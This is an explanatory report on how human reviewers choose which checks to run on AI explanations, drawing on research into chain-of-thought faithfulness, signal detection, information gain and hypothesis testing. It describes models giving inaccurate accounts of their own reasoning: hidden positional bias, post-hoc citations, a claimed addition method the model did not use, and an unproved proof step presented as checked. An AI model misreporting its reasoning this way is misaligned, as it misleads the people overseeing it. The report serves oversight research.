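# How human reviewers choose what to check in AI explanations

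## What a reviewer of an AI explanation can check

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons for their answers. Some write out their reasoning step by step before answering, in text called a chain of thought or reasoning text. Others add a justification afterwards. Both count as explanations, and in medicine, law or university grading, a human reviewer often has to decide whether to accept them. The reviewer seldom has time to test everything, so the outcome depends on a few checks, such as inspecting one step, opening one source or asking one question, and on how the reviewer chose them. Reviewers may use their own judgement, follow a script, follow up on something the model wrote, take a second model's advice or choose at random. Few experiments have studied that choice directly, and most of the evidence comes from related research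 on fact verification, debates between models and how people test hypotheses.

A geography question shows how much a reviewer's choice of what to check can matter. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro. The model answered in five steps: (1) the river is in India; (2) the Salar is a salt pan in Argentina; (3) India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern; (4) nothing in the Northern Hemisphere can be south of something in the Southern; (5) so the answer is no. Suppose the model had also linked to an encyclopedia article on the river, and the reviewer had time for two checks. Opening the article would confirm step 1, and thinking through step 4 would confirm that it is true. The final answer is also correct.

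A reviewer could also have swapped the two places in the question, and the model would have done worse on that check. When the researchers asked whether the Salar lies south of the Ajay, the model again answered no, although the right answer is yes. It replaced its rule about hemispheres with the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs of the original question and in 126 of 200 runs of the swapped one.

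### Five faults

The plainest fault is a wrong answer, such as that second "no".

A model can reach a right answer through a wrong step. Arcuschin and colleagues also gave models problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, correctly answered that only n = 1 works. But it tried only one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every n greater than 1. One failed attempt doesn't prove that.

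A cited source can be false, or irrelevant to the claim it is cited for. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a paper on systems that retrieve documents and cite them, describes a model that answers from its training and cites a document only because it contains the answer's words. In a subtler example, the model also answers from its training but cites a document that does support the answer. The citation is correct but misrepresents where the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful in this way on questions based on Wikipedia. Rewarding models for correct answers during training did not lower the rate.

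An explanation can also omit a factor that influenced the model's answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-8B, that had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. Its reasoning text attributed its choice of *Phineas and Ferb* to the show's popularity, but the model chose the show in 30 of 30 responses when it was at the top of the list and in only 4 of 30 when it was at the bottom. A reviewer who checked only whether the show had been popular would have confirmed that it was and missed the effect of its position.

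An explanation that reports the factors that actually produced the answer is a faithful one, and this one was not. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four conditions:

- the steps make a difference to the conclusion (causal relevance);
- the conclusion depends on the reasoning given (causal dependence);
- no critical cause is missing (completeness);
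- the reasoning meets ordinary standards of logic (soundness).

They are inconsistent about soundness. They grant that an honest report of bad reasoning is still honest, yet they also call the conditions jointly necessary. It seems clearer to count bad logic as a wrong step and to use "faithful" only for whether an explanation reports what produced the answer. Even then, faithfulness is hard to measure. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which different measures of faithfulness gave divergent results on the same data.

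The remaining fault, seen in the river example, is that the model states a rule and does not follow it on other inputs. Each explanation may look fine alone, so a reviewer has to compare the two to find the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model tends towards "yes" or "no" on certain types of question and omits this from its explanation. They also consider the possibility that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls, but that cannot account for the river pair, where the facts stayed the same and the argument changed. Across 4,834 pairs of questions, they counted between 0.04 per cent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, two pairs) and 13.49 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) as unfaithful. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

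A model can give a correct answer but an unfaithful explanation of how it got there. Barez and colleagues recount that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size, but described carrying digits when asked how it had done it. An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model places the Ajay in southern Chile, writes that down, and concludes from it, wrongly, that the river lies south of the Salar.

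In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge the faithfulness of over a thousand explanations from four models. The experts judged 185 of the 790 explanations with right answers (23 per cent) unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers (48 per cent) faithful. Their labels are informed guesses based on visible signs such as skipped steps, because nobody can observe a model's internal process by reading its explanation. By those labels, a right answer is still some evidence that an explanation is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which used computed measures of unfaithfulness, found no consistently clear link with correctness.

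### Four checks and what they cost

**Re-deriving a step** takes time and knowledge but no access to the model. The knowledge required depends on the step. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates a triangle's longest side as 16 and then uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Anyone who reads both lines can spot the discrepancy, but checking the Putnam step requires knowing what a proof looks like.

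Time is usually the tighter limit. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to review an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were reviewing grades, but a reviewer with many explanations to check also has little time for each one.

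A reviewer who takes the time to open and read a source learns whether it supports the claim, but not whether the model used it.

**Asking a follow-up question** takes one message, but the reply comes from the same model and is no more guaranteed to be faithful than the first explanation. A narrow question can still reveal an error. When Arcuschin and colleagues opened a new chat with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed it a step from its own Putnam solution and asked whether the step made an obviously invalid deduction, the model answered that it did.

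**Changing the input** means running the model again on an altered prompt, as with the swapped places and the reordered list. The reviewer needs access to the model and some idea of what to alter. Karvonen and colleagues automated the procedure with an investigating model that tries 5 to 15 altered prompts and, in the version used for evaluation, collects 30 responses to each. A full investigation costs about $1–2 in fees to the model's provider, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigating model. A person doing the same work by hand would have to read 150 to 450 responses. A single rerun is far quicker but can miss a contradiction. The model answered "no" to the swapped river question in 63 per cent of runs, so a reviewer who asked it once would have had more than a one-in-three chance of missing the contradiction.

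None of the four checks can catch some faults. Barez and colleagues include hidden shortcuts like the one in 36 + 59 among these, because the written steps can be coherent and consistent throughout. Detecting such shortcuts requires tools that look inside the model. This is part of why Arcuschin and colleagues regard reasoning text as better suited to discounting unreliable answers than to certifying good ones. Finding a bad step is a much stronger reason to distrust an answer than finding none is to trust it.

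### Two distinctions between questions

Follow-ups and altered prompts are both questions put to the model, and they differ in two respects that are easy to run together.

Questions differ partly in when the reviewer chooses them. The reviewer fixes a scripted question before seeing the explanation, and bases an adaptive question on the explanation or on the model's earlier answers.

Questions also differ in what the reviewer can learn from the answer. A question is diagnostic if its likely answer depends on whether a particular fault is present. Otherwise it is uninformative, however closely the reviewer has fitted it to the text. A question can be closely fitted or not, and diagnostic or not. All four combinations occur, and the river example can supply one of each, with the abandoned rule as the fault.

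| | Diagnostic | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| **Scripted** | "Ask every comparison again with the two items swapped." A model that follows its rule changes its answer. | "Why did you answer as you did?" The model will probably restate its five steps either way. |
| **Adaptive** | After reading step 4, in a new chat: "Is Lima south of Delhi?" The hemisphere rule gives yes; the argument about different continents gives no. | After reading step 4: "Why do hemispheres matter here?" A correct geography lesson is likely either way. |

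Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models can explain their own answers. They ran prompts with and without a cue, such as the user's opinion on a moral dispute, to see whether the cue changed the model's answer. Then they asked the model why it had answered as it did. Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion as a reason in 1 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer, and in 1 per cent of the cases where it had not. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model asked the same question about the same transcripts, cited the opinion every time, so neither model's explanations would help a reviewer tell when the opinion had changed the answer.

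The scripted question worked better with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on exam questions that included a cue, such as a professor's supposed view. The model named the cue in 38 per cent of the cases where it had mattered and in 3 per cent of those where it had not. It therefore missed most of the cues that mattered, but when it did name one, that was evidence that the cue had mattered. The question's value to a reviewer can thus range from worthless to moderately diagnostic, depending on the model.

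How much a question can reveal also depends on the fault the reviewer is looking for. "Which districts does the Ajay flow through?" might expose a model that had invented the river, but it would not reveal that the model had abandoned a rule. Probability theory can measure how much a question can reveal, but only once the reviewer has specified the fault.

### Detecting faults and acting on them

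Finding a fault helps only if the reviewer then acts on it. Faas and colleagues call oversight effective when people can detect inaccurate or inadequate outputs and intervene appropriately. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that intervening may involve correcting an output, halting a process, or passing the case to someone else. Oversight takes authority and resources as well as the ability to spot faults, and they judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

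*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, from psychology, to how people detect faults. The theory separates how well a person can tell faulty items from sound ones (sensitivity) from how readily that person reports a fault (response bias). Both are calculated from the hit rate, which is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. A hit rate alone means little, since a reviewer who flags everything scores 100 per cent.

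*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models played the human overseer, includes a result with a hit rate of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 58 per cent. The table shows what those rates would produce for 1,000 explanations if 100 were faulty, alongside the results for a hypothetical reviewer with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

| | Faulty (100) | Sound (900) |
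|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A** (99% / 58%) flags | 99 | 522 |
| Reviewer A passes | 1 | 378 |
| **Reviewer B** (80% / 10%) flags | 80 | 90 |
| Reviewer B passes | 20 | 810 |

Reviewer A lets only one faulty explanation through but rejects more than half of the sound ones, and just 16 per cent of the explanations A flags are faulty. Reviewer B lets 20 faulty explanations through, but 47 per cent of those B flags are faulty.

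A and B are equally good at telling faulty work from sound work. The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. This gives 2.33 − 0.20 for A and 0.84 + 1.28 for B, both about 2.1. They differ in how suspicious they must be before they flag something. Which one an organisation should prefer depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with rejecting sound work.

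Both rates also depend on what counts as faulty. Shen and colleagues' experts found 185 explanations unfaithful even though the answers were right. Flagging one of these is a false alarm if the reviewer is looking for wrong answers, but a correct detection if the reviewer wants to know why the model answered as it did.

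## How much a question can reveal, and which questions people prefer

A question can have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, just as a reviewer can, if one kind of reply counts as a flag. The question's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio of that reply, which determines how much more suspicious the reviewer should become on seeing it.

### Two questions compared

The numbers in this example are invented. A reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that an explanation is unfaithful, and has time to ask only one question.

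For question A, the reviewer asks the model to restate its reason. The reply satisfies the reviewer with probability 0.95 if the explanation is sound and 0.90 if it is unfaithful, because a model that could write a plausible reason once can usually write it again. For question B, the reviewer changes a factor that the explanation called irrelevant and runs the model again. The answer changes with probability 0.10 if the explanation is sound, since answers vary a little between runs, and with probability 0.70 if it is unfaithful.

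Bayes' rule uses these probabilities to update the chance that an explanation is unfaithful. In a set of 1,000 explanations of this kind, 200 would be unfaithful. Under question B, the answer would change for 140 of the unfaithful ones (70 per cent of 200) and 80 of the faithful ones (10 per cent of 800), or 220 in total. If a reviewer sees a changed answer, the chance that the explanation is unfaithful is therefore 140/220, or 0.64.

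Odds make the arithmetic shorter:

odds after the reply = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. A changed answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.10 = 7, so the odds become 7 to 4, or a probability of 0.64, as before.

| Reply | Chance if unfaithful | Chance if sound | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: satisfies | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
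| A: does not satisfy | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.33 |
| B: answer changes | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 0.64 |
| B: answer stays the same | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

A satisfying reply to question A lowers the reviewer's suspicion by less than one percentage point. Ten such replies would lower it to 0.13 if each were independent evidence, while a single unchanged answer under question B lowers it to 0.08. Replies from one model to one request are not independent, so ten replies to A would reveal even less than this comparison suggests.

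The result also depends on the reviewer's initial suspicion. If only 2 per cent of such explanations were unfaithful, a changed answer under B would raise that suspicion to 0.125, so seven out of eight changed answers would be false alarms.

### Valuing a question before asking it

A reviewer has to pick a question without knowing the reply. One way to compare questions is to ask how much uncertainty each can be expected to remove. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. For a fault with probability p, it is

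H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is one half, as with a fair coin, and 0 when the reviewer is certain either way. At the starting suspicion of 0.2, it is 0.72 bits. A question's expected information gain is this starting uncertainty minus the average uncertainty left after the reply, with each possible reply weighted by its probability.

The answer changes in 22 per cent of cases under question B, leaving 0.95 bits of uncertainty, and stays the same in 78 per cent, leaving 0.39 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.22 × 0.95 + 0.78 × 0.39 = 0.51 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.21 bits. The same calculation for question A gives an expected gain of about 0.005 bits, so B's is more than forty times as large.

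A changed answer under B raises the reviewer's uncertainty from 0.72 to 0.95 bits, because a probability of 0.64 is closer to 0.5 than 0.2 is. The changed answer is still valuable because the reviewer learns that this explanation needs another check. An unchanged answer is more common and removes enough uncertainty that B still reduces it on average.

Information gain does not depend on what the reviewer will do next. Suppose the reviewer must now accept or reject the explanation, and the two mistakes are equally bad. A reviewer who asks nothing does best by accepting, which is right 80 per cent of the time. Question A changes neither that decision nor its success rate, because even an unsatisfying reply raises the suspicion only to 0.33. With question B, the reviewer rejects if the answer changes and accepts otherwise, and is right 86 per cent of the time. If missing a fault were much worse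 than wrongly rejecting an explanation, a suspicion of 0.33 might be enough to reject, and question A would then have some use.

Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, compares this measure, which psychologists call probability gain, with information gain and several others. He mainly criticizes Bayesian diagnosticity, which several psychologists had treated as the only proper measure of a question's worth. Bayesian diagnosticity is the average of the likelihood ratios of the possible replies, weighted by how likely each reply is. Ratios below 1 are inverted before averaging.

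The average likelihood ratio is misleading when a question has a reply that would settle the matter but almost never occurs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in question C the reviewer asks the model outright whether it made up its reason. A model with a sound explanation never answers yes, and a model with an unfaithful one answers yes once in a hundred times. That yes has an infinite likelihood ratio, so the average is infinite too, and C ranks above every ordinary question. Yet the reviewer would get a yes in only 2 of 1,000 reviews, and the expected information gain is about 0.005 bits, the same as for question A. The likelihood ratio is still a good measure of what a single reply proves. Nelson also ran an experiment on cases where the measures disagree, and people's choices contradicted the diagnosticity formula.

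All these calculations need the chance of each reply with and without the fault, and a reviewer seldom knows either. Experiments can measure these chances for particular models. Karvonen and colleagues' exam-question figures for the large Qwen model (38 and 3 per cent) give a likelihood ratio of about 13 for a reply that names the cue and 0.64 for one that does not. For the small Qwen model the ratio is 1. Reviewers of a model that hasn't been tested this way can only guess at the ratio.

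### Recognising a good question and thinking of one

In the research on how people choose questions, participants classified imaginary creatures, guessed rules about numbers or looked up the health effects of caffeine. None of them reviewed an AI explanation. What applies to reviewers differs from study to study.

People did best at choosing informative questions in the experiments about imaginary creatures. Nelson reports that Skov and Sherman (1986) told 66 people what share of each of two kinds of creature, gloms and fizos, had various features. The participants then chose which features to ask about so they could tell whether a new creature was a glom or a fizo. They could pick up to five highly informative questions; 68 per cent picked all five and another 18 per cent picked four. In a similar experiment by Slowiaczek and colleagues (1992), participants chose a single question, and 196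 of 199 chose a highly informative one. Both teams scored the questions by diagnosticity, but Nelson got the same rankings with every other measure, so the finding does not depend on that faulty formula.

Those participants had the probabilities in front of them and a list to choose from. A reviewer who has just read an explanation usually has neither. In *Do people ask good questions?*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis found that participants who made up their own questions asked a creative variety of useful ones, but rarely the best one according to a mathematical model of an ideal questioner. When participants judged questions they had not written, they strongly preferred the best. The hard part seems to be thinking of the question. If that holds for reviewers, someone who would never think of question B might still pick it over A from a list.

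Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2019), in *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry*, examine the broader theory behind this research, which they call the optimal experiment design hypothesis: people intuitively test the world much as a good scientist plans an experiment. They consider it perhaps the most successful account of human inquiry, but think it is now used widely enough to need critical scrutiny. The theory is hard to apply to reviewing an explanation because it assumes that people start with a set of possible answers and choose the question that best separates them, whereas a reviewer may not have thought of the fault at all.

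### Testing for a yes

Even when people choose informative questions, they tend to prefer ones whose answer would be yes if their hypothesis were true. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this a positive test strategy. For example, someone who suspects that a stranger is an introvert tends to ask "Are you shy?" even though "Do you enjoy parties?" might be just as informative.

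Such a question can still be diagnostic, since introverts and extroverts tend to answer it differently. Klayman and Ha contrast it with a question from earlier experiments by Snyder and Swann. Participants in those experiments had to find out whether someone was an extrovert, and many chose to ask what the person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts both accept the premise and give similar answers, so the question is as uninformative as "Why do hemispheres matter here?" was in the river example. Trying hard to be sceptical would not make either question more informative.

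Psychologists long regarded positive testing itself as the mistake, largely because of an experiment Peter Wason published in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three, to which he answered yes or no. People typically guessed a rule like "numbers increasing by 2", tried sets that fitted it, such as 6, 8, 10, heard yes, and grew confident. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers. Every set that increases by 2 also fits that rule, so those tests could not show them they were wrong. They would have found out by trying a set that broke their guess, such as 2, 4, 7, because Wason would still have answered yes.

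Of the 29 participants, 6 were right the first time they announced a rule and 21 were right eventually. Wason found that those who were right the first time had proposed 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Klayman and Ha objected that Wason built the task so that positive tests would fail. A guess and the true rule can be related in five ways, and that relationship determines whether a test can refute the guess. The table keeps the guess at "increasing by 2" and varies the true rule.

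| The guess | True rule | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| is too narrow | increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 gets a yes |
| partly overlaps the truth | three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a no | Yes: 4, 6, 2 gets a yes |
| is too broad | consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a no | No |
| has nothing in common with the truth | impossible here, as 2, 4, 6 fits both | Yes, every time | Yes, sometimes |
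| is correct | increasing by 2 | No | No |

Reviewers can be in any of these positions. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a model defers to users who say they are doctors, when it defers to anyone who states an opinion. The suspicion is too narrow, but every prompt in which the user claims to be a doctor will confirm it. The reviewer will discover the broader pattern only by testing a prompt from a user who claims no expertise.

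The river example from the previous section is the opposite case. A reviewer who accepts the explanation expects the model to answer yes whenever the first place is in the Southern Hemisphere and the second is in the Northern. If the model tends to answer no to such comparisons regardless of the places, that expectation is too broad. "Is Lima south of Delhi?" is a positive test, because the rule predicts a yes, and it can expose the problem. Asking whether Delhi is south of Lima would get the expected no whether or not the model follows the rule.

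A reviewer does not know which of these situations applies. Klayman and Ha show that rough estimates of two quantities can still guide the choice. Let p(t) be the share of all cases that really have the property in question, and p(h) the share that the hypothesis picks out. A positive test refutes the hypothesis with probability z⁺, the share of the picked-out cases that lack the property. A negative test refutes it with probability z⁻, the share of the other cases that have the property. There are two ways to count the cases that the hypothesis gets right, and setting them equal gives

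p(h) × (1 − z⁺) = p(t) − (1 − p(h)) × z⁻

If the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as really have the property, so that p(h) = p(t), this reduces to

z⁺ / z⁻ = (1 − p(t)) / p(t)

So when fewer than half of cases have a property, a positive test is more likely than a negative one to prove the hypothesis wrong. In another invented example, a user's opinion swayed 100 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the reviewer's theory is that this happens on moral questions. The model answered 100 moral questions, and the user's opinion swayed 60 of those answers. If the reviewer checks an answer to a moral question, there is a 40 per cent chance of finding no influence, which would refute the theory. If the reviewer checks one of the other 900 answers, the chance of refuting the theory by finding influence is 40 in 900, or about 4 per cent, which is one-ninth as high.

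The argument assumes that the property is rare and that the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the property does. The first condition often holds for faults in explanations, going by the counts of unfaithful citations and contradictory answers in the previous section. The second is harder to rely on, and it failed in Wason's task. Only about one set of three numbers in six is in increasing order, which met the first condition, but participants guessed that the numbers had to increase by exactly 2, which is true of far fewer sets. They had based their guess on a single example and included its accidental features. A reviewer who forms a theory of a model's behaviour from one odd explanation probably also risks making it too narrow.

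How much harm each kind of error does also matters. Klayman and Ha give the example of a personnel director who worries more about hiring incompetent people than about turning away good ones. That director should look for failures among the people judged competent. With a serious infectious disease, missed cases are worse than false alarms, so it makes sense to re-examine people who tested negative. A reviewer with a theory of where a model goes wrong is closer to the second case if answers outside that theory go unchecked.

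People can keep the habit of positive testing and avoid most of its harm. Tweney and colleagues (1980) gave people Wason's task but labelled each set of numbers "DAX" or "MED" instead of answering yes or no. DAX covered every increasing set, and MED covered the rest. Participants proposed even fewer sets that they expected to fall outside the DAX rule, yet they succeeded much more often. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests of each, and a positive test of one is a negative test of the other. A reviewer could do something similar by writing down two theories, one of what the model does if its explanation is faithful and one of what it does if the explanation is not, and then, for each theory, looking for a case it predicts. No study has tried this with explanations.

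### Questions that lean towards an answer

In Wason's task, the experimenter answered accurately regardless of what the participant had in mind. But a search engine or chatbot responds to the wording of the query, so a slanted question can bring back evidence slanted the same way. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 experiments on this, with 9,906 participants.

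They first asked people what they believed about topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and future petrol prices, and then what they would type into Google to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9 and 34 per cent of the search terms leaned in one direction. That direction tended to match the person's existing belief, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was somewhat stronger (0.34) when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

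The experiment closest to a reviewer's situation used replies from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Leung and Urminsky assigned each of 774 participants to read the reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Although the replies generally acknowledged the other side, beliefs moved in the direction of the query, and the two groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart on nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime. (For caffeine, the paper prints a difference of only 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with the high statistical significance it reports.) Because the researchers chose the queries, the experiment isolates the effect of a leaning question on the person who reads the reply, but it cannot show how often people would ask such a question.

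Another experiment followed 751 people from their initial beliefs about caffeine to their Google search terms to their beliefs afterwards. Those who wrote their own search terms stayed slightly closer to their original views than those who had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of belief before the search was associated with 0.64 of a point afterwards in the first group and 0.55 in the second. The researchers estimated that the wording of the search accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64, so people mostly kept their opinions for other reasons.

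In the studies that measured intent, only 5 to 11 per cent of participants said they had written their query to confirm what they already believed, and excluding them changed the results little. This affects the choice of remedy, because people who do not know that their questions favour their existing beliefs are unlikely to correct them unprompted.

Leung and Urminsky tried several remedies. Having people search a second time did not weaken the link between their original and final beliefs, although with only 130 participants that experiment could have missed a modest effect. It worked better to have people consider, before searching, how their beliefs might have differed had they used the opposite search term. When participants searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, this prompt cut the gap between the two groups by about half, from 1.67 points on the rating scale to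 0.87.

Broadening the chatbot's answers changed beliefs without any effort from the user. In one of these experiments, 793 people each asked a chatbot their own question about how age affects mental ability. Leung and Urminsky had instructed one version of the chatbot to give the most relevant and accurate answer and another to cover several perspectives, both in about 250 words. Half the participants used each version. Average beliefs about ageing were more positive after the broad answers (3.98 against 3.40), and participants rated the two versions as equally useful and relevant. These studies measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate.

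A similar effect is plausible among reviewers. Someone who has just read a convincing explanation may ask "What evidence supports step 3?" and get a list of supporting evidence. To counter this, the reviewing tool could include the best case against the step in every reply, whatever the reviewer asked. But Leung and Urminsky expect the effect only where beliefs shape the question, the question shapes the answer, and people are willing to change their minds, which an experienced reviewer with firm views may not be. They also warn that broader results can bring in more misinformation. A model that has to object to every step will presumably produce some bad objections, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

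### When a model writes the questions

A reviewer could have a language model think up the questions, but models show the same preference for positive tests. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a version of Wason's task. Each game began with three numbers that fitted a hidden rule. For 45 rounds, the model alternated between stating its current guess and proposing a new set, and it was told whether each set fitted the rule. The test games used 16 rules, such as "all odd" and "descending", and each model played 80 games. To classify the tests, the researchers had another model turn each guess into a short program that checked whether the next set fitted the guess.

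The results cover eight models, three of which ran both with and without written reasoning before each reply, making eleven configurations in total. Without special instructions, all eleven proposed more sets that fitted their guess than sets that contradicted it. The most balanced tried 0.72 contradicting sets for every fitting one, and the least balanced tried 0.14, or about one for every seven. Success in finding the rule ranged from 6 to 73 per cent.

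The researchers then tried two instructions that had helped people. One was to pick a feature of the example, propose a set that was opposite in that respect, and see whether the rule still held. The other was the DAX and MED version of the task. According to the paper, such instructions raised the average rate of discovery from 42 to 56 per cent, but those averages match only the six cases in which models reasoned before replying. In the five cases without reasoning, the average calculated from the paper's figures rose from 19 to 25 per cent with the first instruction but fell to 13 per cent with the second.

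Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that Klayman and Ha's objection applies here as well. They keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad, but a few are narrow, such as "all cube numbers", and a model whose guess is too broad can refute it with a positive test. Success also depends on more than the balance between the two kinds of test. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33 to 41 per cent, even though its ratio of contradicting to fitting sets fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The gains from the instructions are better evidence than the ratio because they are gains in how often models found the rule.

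Another test came closer to checking an explanation. The researchers trained the small Qwen3-8B on examples of testing opposites in the number game, then gave it problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. When an answer was wrong, they told the model so and let it review its reasoning and try again, up to five times. The trained version eventually solved 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 33 per cent for the original. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the gain was too small to rule out chance. Unlike these models, a reviewer is usually not told that there is a mistake to find.

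All eight models are now well behind the newest ones, and none of them had to write questions for a person to ask. Still, a model with this habit might offer a reviewer several questions that an unfaithful explanation would pass as easily as a faithful one. Telling the model to look for a case where the explanation would fail takes one sentence in the prompt, and these results suggest it is more likely to help a model that reasons before it replies. Nobody has yet measured whether this instruction would produce more questions like B and fewer like A.

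## Which parts of an explanation reviewers examine

A reviewer has to decide whether to check the explanation at all, and then where in it to look, before choosing a question. Without a script or an adviser, people seem to base these decisions on what strikes them as odd, how much is at stake and what they feel able to judge. Much of the evidence is self-reported, and people may overstate how carefully they check.

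### Deciding whether to check

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, about false but plausible output from ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used large language models, 38 per cent said they always verified the output, 51 per cent selectively, and 11 per cent never.

A quarter of participants said that whether they checked an answer depended on how much a mistake would affect them. They would check material for a university essay but not a piece of general knowledge. Others checked when an answer looked wrong or unclear, and one described following a "gut instinct" when something seemed strange. Another participant was more likely to check if an error would matter, if the answer seemed illogical, or if they knew too little to judge it themselves.

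Looking for strangeness is a poor way to find the faults described at the start of this report, because explanations with those faults can look normal. The five steps about the Ajay River, for example, read well and were true. Ryser and colleagues recommend using intuition to quickly filter out implausible answers, but they also cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's warning that intuitive judgements can create unwarranted confidence.

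A lack of knowledge made one participant check more, but Ryser and colleagues thought it was also the usual reason why others did not check at all. One participant who did not check thought ChatGPT was reputable. Only 3 per cent of participants explained why they didn't verify, so this finding is tentative.

The 38 per cent figure is probably too high. Some participants who said they always verified also said they relied on the model's summaries uncritically. The survey included an example of a false answer, which immediately reduced some participants' trust and may have made their answers more cautious. In a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which Ryser and colleagues cite, 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

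Checking may also depend on whether people work alone. Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Deliberate in Teams*, asked 96 students on a data analytics course how they had used language models in three individual assignments and three stages of a team project. Among those who had used a model, the share who did not verify its outputs was 3.7 per cent for individual work and 8.1 per cent for team work. The gap was larger across all responses, where "I did not verify the outputs" made up 7.4 per cent for individual work and 32.6 per cent for team work, because many students had not used a model for the team project, especially in its first stage, and so had nothing to verify.

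The paper's percentages work out to about 9 of 242 individual uses and 15 of 185 team uses. Eight of the 15 came from the first team task, in which students chose a topic and looked for data but wrote no code. In the two later team tasks, which involved coding, the rate was about 5 per cent, only slightly higher than in individual work.

The larger change was in how often students reported running tests on a model's output, which they did in 59.5 per cent of individual uses and 20.5 per cent of team uses. Without the first team task, the team figure is still only about 22 per cent. Nizamani and colleagues suggest that each team member may assume someone else will catch the errors, though they did not test this. If they are right, assigning two reviewers to the same explanation could make each of them less careful.

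Some people check an answer without examining the explanation at all. Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, surveyed about 100 engineering students at the start and end of a semester on how they checked AI answers. The number who said they re-solved the problem themselves rose from 25 to 30, while the number who said they traced the AI's steps fell from 34 to 26. Descriptions of minimal or conditional checking rose from 5 to 12. Language models sorted the students' written answers into these categories, and the researchers had no human-coded sample to compare them with. The share of students who had never used AI for the subject also fell from 33 to 6 per cent over the semester, so some of the change may come from new users.

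Solving the problem again is a strong test of the answer, but a student who gets the same result learns nothing about the model's steps.

### Where readers start

People who do read the steps begin in different places. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to understand a reasoning text that contained errors, find the wrong steps and explain what had caused the errors. One participant first considered whether the model's plan was reasonable. Another concentrated on passages with key assumptions or results, and a third looked for errors where the model repeated itself.

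Each approach probably catches different errors. Reading the plan could reveal an unsuitable method, and checking the assumptions could reveal a false one. Looking for repetition would have missed the unproved claim in the Putnam solution. Chen and colleagues did not measure which approach found more errors, and nine people are too few to show how common each approach is.

Participants also found the text long and repetitive. Some could not connect conclusions to their premises when the model corrected itself or changed direction. To check a claim, they searched the web or compared it with what they already knew.

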